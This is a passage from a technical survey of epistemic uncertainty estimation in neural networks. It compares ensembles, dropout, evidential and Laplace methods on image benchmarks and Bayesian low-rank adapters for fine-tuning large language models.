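The ensemble underestimates epistemic uncertainty because all its members train on the same dataset, so it doesn't capture how much the answer would change with different data. With 100 points, its average bias was 0.147, and the square of that, 0.022, is about three times its estimated epistemic variance. The evidential network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose as data were added, when it should have fallen.

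Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking for bias separately on held-out data. But in their own table, the epistemic estimate from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 100 points was about 50 times the reference, so it was not a lower bound. Its noise estimate was also far too high, at 9.08 against 0.83, and they attribute such high values to a failure to learn the data. The run is therefore weak evidence about exact posteriors, but it shows that the most principled method can give useless numbers on a one-dimensional problem if the model or the sampler is badly set up.

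Another approach is to predict the error directly. *DEUP* trains a second model on the errors the main model makes on data outside its training set. This can detect bias, but only where someone has collected such data.

### Disagreement that shrinks in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected mutual information to fall with more data and to rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of 10 networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the network size and the amount of data. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. With ensembles of ResNet-18 networks, it rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then fell.

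The low mutual information made unfamiliar images harder to detect. House numbers got lower values than familiar images when large networks were trained on few CIFAR-10 images, and also when small networks were trained on many, so the score was worse than guessing. It worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. Fellaji and Pennerath do not determine the cause.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. Averages disagree less than the predictions they combine. Suppose that half of all trained networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 0.53 bits. If each ensemble member instead averages two of these networks, chosen at random, the mutual information falls to 0.27 bits,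 and with 16 networks per member it is about 0.03. The underlying networks still disagree by 0.53 bits, but the usual calculation measures only the disagreement between members.

Kirsch confirmed this for explicit groups by training 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and dividing them into ever larger sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles grew, mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed and detection slowly worsened. Kirsch also looked for hidden disagreement inside a single wide network by training masks that pick out 10 sub-networks, each accurate and as different from the others as possible. Their mutual information nearly matched that of 10 separately trained networks, but their entropy was worse at flagging unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiment does not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

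Lower disagreement is not always harmful. On handwritten digits, Kirsch found that wider networks had lower mutual information but were slightly better at separating digits from clothing, because the scores for both shrank but kept their order. Fellaji and Pennerath's larger networks were also more accurate, so some of the drop in disagreement on familiar images may be justified.

Fellaji and Pennerath used ensembles and dropout, and Kirsch used ensembles and sub-networks taken from single models, so their results are evidence against those approximations, not against the posterior. The collapse in uncertainty is predictable for dropout, because its spread shrinks as the number of units grows, according to the formula of Osband and colleagues. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, whose variance away from the data does not vanish.

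## Which methods do better on tasks that use uncertainty

Nobody can check a large network's model uncertainty against the correct value, because computing the exact posterior is infeasible. Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only approximates it, and takes an enormous amount of computation. Researchers therefore usually compare methods on tasks that use the uncertainty.

Mutual information is a prediction that could in principle be tested against data, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). For a Bayesian model it equals the expected regret, which is the extra loss a model suffers compared with a forecaster who knows the true class probabilities. For the three weight settings that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 1 bit whichever label arrives. If the true probability is 0.9,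 the ideal forecaster's average loss is 0.469 bits, so the regret is 0.531 bits. The regret is also 0.531 bits if the true probability is 0.1, and zero if it is 0.5. The average of these three regrets is 0.354 bits, the mutual information in the first table.

Measuring the actual regret requires the true class probabilities for that input, but most datasets have only one label per image. In this example, a single label gives no information about the regret, because the loss is 1 bit in every case.

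### Three tasks and their measures

In selective prediction, the model declines the inputs on which it is most uncertain. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share declined, and the area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Suppose a network classifies four of five images correctly. If the misclassified image has the highest uncertainty, the accuracy is 80% with no images declined and 100% with one to four declined, for an average of 96%. If it has the lowest uncertainty, the average is 54%. Declining images in random order would give 80% on average.

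The area also depends on the network's accuracy. A network that is right 97% of the time would have an area of 97% even with random uncertainty scores, which is higher than the area for the perfect ordering in the example. Paplhám and colleagues therefore rescale the area so that 0 means the best possible ordering for a given network and 1 means a random ordering.

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the model has to flag unfamiliar inputs, and the measure is again the AUROC. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

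In active learning, the model chooses which inputs people should label next, and researchers retrain it after each round. The usual measure is the average test accuracy over the rounds.

### The probly benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on selective prediction and OOD detection, and released a Python package of the same name that implements them. Their main network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet for 20 passes through the data, starting from publicly available trained weights, and ran each experiment three times. They also trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10.

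The ensembles had ten members, and the variational and dropout networks made 100 passes per prediction. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it. They ranked images by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. For ImageNet, the "near" unfamiliar images show objects outside its 1,000 classes, many of them similar to objects in those classes. The "far" images show textures and wild species. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100, and the far ones include digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

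The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for selective prediction and the AUROC for OOD detection, all in percent.

| Method | ImageNet: selective | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: selective | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 91.4 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 99.4 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
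| Feature density | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper, same ten networks | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Mean-field variational network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
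| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

In selective prediction on ImageNet, the single network trailed the ensemble by 0.8 points but beat dropout, the Laplace approximation and both evidential methods. Some of the ensemble's lead may come from its higher accuracy. Selective prediction uses total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part that a single network can represent well, so the task is a weak test of model uncertainty.

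Differences were larger in far-OOD detection. On ImageNet, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation each gained about four points over the single network, while dropout and the variational network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, dropout and the variational network did worse than the single network, and the variational network was the worst in the table on all three measures. So a distribution over weights does not guarantee better detection, and the quality of the approximation matters a great deal. Ensembles may be able to do better than the ImageNet result, because all ten members started from the same trained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning.

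A good AUROC is not evidence that a score measures model uncertainty, or that its values are correct. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all of a single network's logits by one number chosen on held-out data. The network still has one set of weights, so its mutual information is zero for every input. Yet its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 80.3%, higher than dropout's or the variational network's.

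### The choice of score

The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble. It finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class, then forms the set of all probability distributions within those limits, called a credal set. The epistemic score is the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest. For the three settings with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. On CIFAR-10, changing only the score raised the ensemble's AUROC on far images from 92.8% to 95.2%.

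Hofman and colleagues also replaced mutual information with a disagreement score based on the zero-one loss, which is the share of wrong answers. This score is zero whenever every member picks the same class. If two networks give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.09 bits but their zero-one disagreement is 0. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, this change lowered the AUROC from 89.8% to 63.3% for dropout and from 94.8% to 87.7% for the ensemble.

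Hofman and colleagues describe the scores as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, but their ImageNet results include exceptions. One method trains ten final layers on top of a shared network. Ranking its predictions by the top averaged probability instead of by entropy raised its area under the accuracy-rejection curve from 90.2% to 92.5%. That gain is almost three times the deep ensemble's lead over the single network.

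Sharing most of the network also hurt OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, the method that trains ten linear classifiers on the same features scored 49.8% on far-OOD images, the same as guessing. The classifiers probably end at nearly the same weights, just as the members of an ensemble of one-weight models all end at 1.8.

### Why evidential results vary so much

The benchmark results only partly support the theoretical case against evidential training. Both evidential methods did badly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the standard evidential network beat the variational network on all three measures and beat dropout on near images. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark paper and the 2022 paper that criticised evidential losses, but the code is public and the CIFAR-10 results hardly favour the Bayesian methods.

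Other studies have found evidential networks competitive with the best methods. Shen, Ryu and colleagues' network reached about 96% on house numbers, which they attribute to its resemblance to energy-based detection. They found that smaller weights on the evidence penalty worked better and tried none above 0.1, whereas Hofman and colleagues used a weight of 1 on CIFAR-10. The two losses differ, but the heavier penalty may explain some of the gap in results.

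The type of unfamiliar image matters too. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured these AUROC values, in percent:

| Method | Random noise | House numbers | Classes from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.4 | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.5 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Evidential network | 93.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 |

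The evidential network was best on pure noise and worst on real photographs. This is weak evidence, because Ray ran most methods once and the baselines look unevenly trained. The single network classified only 87.1% of familiar images correctly, compared with 82.0% for the evidential network and 95.3% for the ensemble.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) explains one reason evidential networks are often hard to train. The ReLU that Sensoy and colleagues used turns every negative raw output into zero evidence, so small changes to that output have no effect. If all the outputs for a labelled training image are negative, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes gives no gradient in this case either.

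More classes make this worse. With the negative log-probability loss and a ReLU, the gradient that corrects a wrong class is at most 1/K for K classes, or 0.001 on ImageNet, compared with up to 1 in an ordinary softmax classifier. Pandey and colleagues report that an evidential network with a ReLU and the squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below a softmax network. Using exp(o) as the evidence restores the larger gradients, though they still fade as the evidence approaches zero. To fix this, they add a loss term, weighted by the vacuity, that raises the true class's output when it is negative.

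Hofman and colleagues already used the exponential activation, so the ReLU problem can't explain their ImageNet result. Fading gradients might explain it, but the team did not test this. An evidential network can score poorly because it trained badly, or well because its penalty was tuned for detection, so its score doesn't show whether the width of the Dirichlet is meaningful.

*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) combines dropout sampling with Dirichlet methods by computing the Dirichlet parameters from the sampled class probabilities. It reports promising results in detecting noisy and unfamiliar inputs in both tabular and image data. Sampling takes several forward passes, so the method loses the Dirichlet methods' advantage of needing only one.

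### A comparison on brain signals

Methods may rank differently on other tasks than they do on image benchmarks. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared seven methods for brain–computer interfaces that interpret the brain signals of people imagining a body movement. Pooled over several datasets, Monte Carlo dropout detected unfamiliar signals best, with a detection score 0.071 above softmax confidence and 0.057 above a deep ensemble. The ensemble scored 0.014 above softmax confidence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feature density and a similar method based on distance to class centres did worst, with feature density 0.095 below the ensemble.

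This nearly reverses the usual order. Gillis and Trappenberg rate feature density and other distance-based single-pass methods among the best for out-of-distribution detection. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for anyone who needs one method for all tasks, and feature density for anyone without enough computing power for ensembles. In their ImageNet experiments, training took about 25 hours for ensemble-based methods and three hours for a single model. But in their table, feature density scored 9.6 points below the single network on near-ImageNet images. Feature density depends on features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so it is worth testing on the intended kind of data first.

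### Choosing which data to label

Active learning seems like the natural test of model uncertainty, because mutual information measures how much a new label is expected to change the posterior over weights. Hofman and colleagues ran active learning on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. The first tabular dataset describes handwritten letters in 26 classes, and training began with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. The second is synthetic, with five classes, and training went from 100 labels to 1,600. The table gives the average test accuracy over the rounds, in percent. Margin sampling requests labels for the examples where a network's top two class probabilities are closest.

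| Method | Letters, epistemic score | Synthetic, epistemic score | Synthetic, total score | CIFAR-10, epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 93.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 95.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 78.3 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.2 | 65.5 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Laplace approximation | 94.6 | 57.4 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
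| Variational network | 95.5 | 31.6 | 43.5 | 78.3 |
| Evidential network | 17.7 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 62.2 |

On the synthetic data, every method that keeps several weight settings did worse than a single network with the examples to label chosen at random, and scores based on epistemic uncertainty did worse than those based on total uncertainty. On the letters, dropout and the ensemble did slightly better than margin sampling. The ensemble had a clear lead on CIFAR-10, but Hofman and colleagues attribute most of it to better predictions, because the ensemble with randomly chosen examples matched the single network with margin sampling.

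They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label is useful. The pool of unlabelled data probably matters too, since softmax entropy performed badly when Mukhoti and colleagues filled the pool with ambiguous digits, whose labels teach a network little.

Some of the figures reflect failures to learn rather than bad choices of data. The evidential network averaged 17.7% on the letters, so it hardly learned the task. The variational network averaged 31.6% on the synthetic data, where guessing gives about 20%. It had two layers of 1,024 units and at most 1,600 labels, and Coker and colleagues found that wide mean-field networks tend to ignore the data under these conditions. This is a likely explanation for the low average, but their theorem doesn't cover the network's ReLU units.

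### Data with known label distributions

Some datasets have many labels per image, and the proportions approximate the true class probabilities. Hofman and colleagues used them to test whether the predictions of a ten-network ensemble vary enough to cover those probabilities. For each test image, they checked whether any weighted average of the networks' predictions matched the annotators' distribution. This was the case for only 3.1% of microscope images of mouse bone, a dataset with three classes and about 15 labels per image, compared with 23.0% of synthetic shapes and 26.7% of a small set of MRI scans.

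The test is hard to pass on images where the annotators all agree, because the networks rarely output a probability of exactly 1. Even so, the ensemble looks overconfident. On the mouse bone images, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten probabilities for a class averaged 0.12, while the average prediction was off by about 0.15 per class. Another credal method, which trains its members to differ, covered 83.3% of the MRI distributions, but its ranges averaged 0.67 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

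They also tested conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one for a chosen share of inputs, in this case 90%. On the mouse bone images, the sets reached the 90% target on average, but they included at least 90% of the annotators' votes for only 74% to 79% of individual images. The guarantee applies on average over all inputs, so the set can still be too small for many of them.

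These experiments cover only credal and conformal methods. Paplhám and colleagues used annotator distributions to compute the regret for 14 methods from the probly package, including dropout, ensembles, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks. They ranked the methods by how well each one's epistemic score identified high-regret images, then compared this ranking with the one from the usual tasks using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

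| Test for epistemic scores | CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image | Median of five real-world image datasets | Guessing ages from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.21 (all OOD images) | 0.64 |
| Far-OOD detection | 0.04 | | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10, how methods rank in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is almost unrelated to how they rank at identifying avoidable errors (regret). Noise alone doesn't explain this, because the regret rankings from two different random seeds correlated at 0.93. With other loss functions, the correlation between the OOD and regret rankings rose to between 0.22 and 0.53.

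Paplhám and colleagues explain the mismatch by deriving the ideal score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar inputs at x, which doesn't involve labels or the network's predictions. A clear photograph of a cat from an unusual camera should therefore score higher than a familiar-looking image that the network consistently gets wrong, even if the network classifies the cat perfectly. Regret would rank the two images in the opposite order.

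The close agreement with selective prediction depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, regret made up about 69% of the networks' loss, so the images with the highest total loss were nearly always those with the highest regret. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full annotator distributions, they made fewer avoidable errors, and results on the two tasks could differ. On one set of tree images, the correlation between them fell to 0.25.

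Networks also chose new training images by the true regret, which no practical method could calculate. On most of the real-world image datasets, this did no better than random choice, and it was sometimes several percent worse. An image can have a high regret and still teach the network little about other images.

Regret also includes errors caused by poor optimisation or an unsuitable architecture, so it is broader than model uncertainty, and the annotators' votes only approximate the truth. But measuring regret still tests the practical reason for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues proved that if a model must limit both its total loss and its regret while declining as few inputs as possible, the ideal score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts. On the two datasets where total loss and regret clearly differed, they gave each method the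 best possible weights for its own two estimates. Compared with using only the better of its two estimates, this brought the typical method just 4% closer to the ideal on one dataset and 9% closer on the other.

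## Distributions over the weights of large language models

The comparisons so far mostly used image classifiers with millions of weights. A large language model has billions of weights but is also a classifier. At each step it reads the text so far, gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. These probabilities come from a point estimate, so the mutual information between the next token and the weights is zero for every text.

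### Ambiguous wording

The entropy of the next token is a poor guide to model uncertainty, because several continuations are often equally good. Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each as the next word in a description of a house. The entropy is 1 bit, and more data would not reduce it, since English allows both words. The entropy is also 1 bit if the model completes "The war ended in" with 1648 or 1659 at one half each, but one more history book could settle the answer. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) classify synonyms and the many ways to begin a sentence as aleatoric uncertainty, and note that a point estimate gives only the total uncertainty.

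A distribution over weights can distinguish the two cases. If every plausible weight setting splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large", the mutual information is zero. If half of the settings give 1648 a probability of 1 and the other half do the same for 1659, the mutual information is 1 bit. But if half give "big" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, although the choice of word hardly matters. Mutual information includes disagreement about wording as well as facts, and a long answer can be worded in far more ways than a one-word answer.

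### Low-rank adapters

A Gaussian over 7 billion weights that includes every correlation between them would need a covariance matrix with 49 billion billion entries. Even ten sampled copies of an 8-billion-weight model take up 160 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Most researchers therefore keep a distribution over a small subset of the weights and leave the rest at their trained values.

That part is usually a low-rank adapter. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does so without changing the original weights. A layer with the weight matrix W₀ uses

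W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts only A and B. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 8 is the rank. W₀ then has 16.8 million entries, and A and B together have 65,536.

Ordinary LoRA ends with one A and one B, which is another point estimate. The Bayesian versions approximate a posterior over A and B given the fine-tuning data D, and average over it:

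p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

The smallest adapter has one number in A and one in B. If the frozen weight is zero, this is the two-weight network y = vwx from earlier, with the same two mirror-image peaks. Larger adapters have the same kind of symmetry, because multiplying B by an invertible 8-by-8 matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining uses so much data that the model is reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuning uses far less and often makes the model overconfident. But a distribution over adapters treats the frozen weights as known, so it covers uncertainty about how to adapt the model to the new task but not about what it learned before.

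### Laplace approximations on adapters

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and then fitted a Laplace approximation to the roughly 6 million adapter weights. They used the Kronecker-factored version and linearised the model to make predictions. One of the two Kronecker matrices for each part of an adapter would be as large as the pretrained weight matrix W₀, so they kept only a low-rank approximation of it. They chose the prior variance by maximising the Laplace estimate of the evidence, which needs no validation data.

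They tested the method on six sets of common-sense questions with multiple-choice or true/false answers. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on four of them. Lower is better for both the calibration error, which is in percentage points, and the negative log-likelihood.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Laplace | Calibration error: ordinary | Calibration error: Laplace | Negative log-likelihood: ordinary | Negative log-likelihood: Laplace |
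|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 67.4% | 67.3% | 31.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande, medium | 73.4% | 73.4% | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 85.1% | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because the Laplace approximation leaves the trained adapter where it is, but the probabilities change greatly. Winogrande questions have two possible answers, so always giving each a probability of one half would score 0.69. The ordinary model was right two thirds of the time but scored 3.15, because it was extremely confident in many of its wrong answers.

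Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, achieves much of this gain. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to tune either the temperature or the Laplace prior. On the small Winogrande set, temperature scaling lowered the negative log-likelihood from 2.75 to 0.68, and the Laplace approximation lowered it to 0.66. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67, and the Laplace approximation lowered it to 0.62. The Laplace approximation was usually better calibrated too, but on ARC-Challenge temperature scaling had the lower calibration error, 4.6 against 7.5.

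The model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA was also tested on questions from other subjects. On law, its calibration error fell from 35.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 24.7 with the Laplace approximation, with accuracy at about 37% in both cases. Even with the approximation, the model's confidence was far from its accuracy.

A posterior over adapters can also serve as the prior for the next dataset, which a point estimate cannot do. Duffield and colleagues trained about 200,000 adapter weights of Llama 2 on one book after another. With ordinary training, the model got worse at predicting the earlier books. When they used a Laplace approximation, the loss on earlier books stayed low, because the posterior from each book penalised later changes to the weights that book had determined well.

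### Variational adapters

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLoB* that a Laplace approximation can only describe the region around the adapter weights that training has found. Their method, a version of Bayes by Backprop, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of A during fine-tuning. It keeps a point estimate for B because LoRA starts B at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the original model, and random noise in both matrices would make the early steps too erratic.

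Fixing B also limits the distribution, because every sampled change to W₀ combines the same 8 columns of B. The layer's 4,096 outputs can therefore vary in only 8 directions.

BLoB uses ten samples of A for each prediction. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same model and datasets. They also tried using only the mean of A, which gives a single network.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: mean only | Accuracy: 10 samples | Calibration error: ordinary | Calibration error: mean only | Calibration error: 10 samples |
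|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 69.0% | 70.9% | 69.1% | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Winogrande, medium | 74.5% | 74.6% | 73.7% | 20.6 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.1% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 29.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.7% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.5% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| BoolQ | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.0% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

As with IVON on images, the mean alone gives a somewhat better single network, and averaging over samples provides most of the improvement in calibration. On most of these datasets, averaging also loses the mean's small gain in accuracy.

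The ranking of BLoB against Laplace is less certain. Wang and colleagues reran the Laplace method and measured a calibration error of 33.3 on ARC-Easy, much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 5.4. Ensembles did surprisingly badly in both papers. Three separately trained adapters lowered the calibration error on the small Winogrande set only from 31.2 to 24.7 in one paper and from 29.8 to 28.5 in the other. The adapters in an ensemble share all their frozen weights, which probably limits how much their predictions can differ.

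Later methods mostly try to make variational adapters smaller or simpler. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) describes two. ScalaBL puts a list of 8 random numbers between B and A, so each adapted matrix needs 8 variances instead of BLoB's 32,768. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) starts from an ordinary adapter and searches for the largest noise level, shared by all the weights, that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. The width of the resulting distribution depends partly on the tolerance, much as the width in Monte Carlo dropout depends on the dropout rate.

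Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, base the structure of their posterior on Gaussian processes and show that their method reduces to ordinary LoRA as the posterior's uncertainty shrinks to zero. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, the method cut calibration error by up to 84% and took about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) averages over ten random on/off masks. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) points to an option that needs less computation, a distribution over the last layer only.

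*BaLoRA* (2026) uses a small network to set the variance of A separately for each input. The average of its adapters is an ordinary adapter, so users can merge it into W₀ and predict with no extra computation. But the merged model has a single set of weights, so its mutual information is again zero. Letting the variance depend on the input also departs from the weight posterior p(θ | D), which is the same for every input.

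### Sampling 218 million weights of Llama 3

Duffield and colleagues sampled a larger part of a language model, the last attention layer of Llama 3, which has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They froze the other weights, ran ten chains of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in parallel on science textbooks, and kept the final weights of each chain.

They tested the model by removing the last word from 100 scientific statements and asking it to supply the missing word. They repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the original statements from the translations.

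| | Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | One long chain | Ten parallel chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, mutual information | | | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Loss on English statements | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| Loss on Samoan statements | 11.41 | 9.87 | 9.98 | 9.83 |

The detection score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. Averaging ten networks accounted for two thirds of that gain, since their total uncertainty scored 0.90, and separating out the mutual information added the rest. The loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so the typical probability given to the correct continuation fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. The increase in loss is about one and a half times the standard deviation between random seeds for ordinary fine-tuning.

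The single long chain's mutual information scored 0.17, which means it was usually lower on Samoan than on English. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed at one peak and collected nearly identical networks, whose agreement looked like certainty. Large image classifiers trained on few examples showed a similar reversal.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test used 100 statements, and Samoan is so unlike English that a simple language detector could tell them apart. Duffield and colleagues also compared ten sampled networks with one ordinary network, so their result doesn't show how much sampling adds over an ordinary ensemble of ten. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes an ensemble of ten adapters among its baselines.

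### Evidential fine-tuning

Evidential training is the obvious rival, since it would need one pass per prediction where these methods typically need ten.

A Dirichlet output suits multiple-choice questions much better than free text. With a flat prior, the standard evidential loss trains the model towards a Dirichlet parameter of 1 + ν for the true answer and 1 for every other answer. With four options, ν = 26 gives the true answer a mean probability of 27/30, or 90%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same ν gives the true token 0.03%, because the other 99,999 tokens each add 1 to the sum of the parameters. Reaching 90% would take a ν of about 900,000. Prior parameters far below 1 would avoid this, but such a prior is no longer flat and favours confident predictions.

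The known faults of evidential losses also matter more for fine-tuned language models. The target vacuity does not depend on the size of the fine-tuning set, even though scarce data are the reason for wanting uncertainty after fine-tuning. The loss of Sensoy and colleagues also tends to make ambiguous inputs hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones, and ambiguity is common in ordinary prose, where several next words are often about equally likely.

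### Whether the extra computation is worth it

Samplawski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these methods, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They argue that the usual question sets are a poor test because modern models can answer many of the questions before fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8%. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size.

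The benefit of a distribution over weights depended on the amount of data, as it should for a weight posterior. When an 8-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on Winogrande sets of increasing size, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores on the small sets, but the scores of all methods converged on the large ones.

The Bayesian methods did best when the model had to choose its own training examples. Samplawski and colleagues started with 10 labelled plots of mathematical functions and added 10 in each round. The ordinary models chose new plots by entropy, and the Bayesian models chose them by mutual information. Every Bayesian method except Laplace reached a better log-likelihood than the ordinary models. ScalaBL did especially well, though Samplawski also led the work on that method. Averaging over weights improves the log-likelihood whichever examples a model chooses, so the result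 doesn't show how much the choice of examples helped.

Prediction with ten samples was much slower than with one network, but it needed no more memory because the samples ran one after another. Laplace needed far more memory than the other methods as the models grew. Yang and colleagues reported an overhead of 1% to 5%, but they measured it during fine-tuning on a single model size, so the two results don't conflict. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They recommend Bayesian adapters where the base model knows little about the task and labels are scarce.

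Sommer and Rügamer are more optimistic, but mainly about classification. They note that many companies use language models to sort cases, support diagnoses or select documents, where the set of answers is fixed and disagreement between weight settings has a clear meaning. For open-ended text, they write that the "exact benefits are still unclear". They argue that storage need not be an obstacle, because an organisation able to train a very large model could also store several copies of it, and sampling an adapter is enough for everyone else. They cite Yang and colleagues and Duffield and colleagues as successes in sampling low-rank adapters, but Yang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, and Duffield and colleagues sampled a full attention layer.

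Sampling also takes more computation for open-ended text. With ten samples, a multiple-choice answer takes ten passes, but a 500-token answer takes 5,000. Wang and colleagues tested BLoB only on classification and say its use for generating text needs more study. Sampling only the adapter weights may also miss the errors that matter most in generated text. If a model gives a false date that it learned in pretraining, the error lies in the frozen weights that all the samples share, so the samples will probably agree on it.
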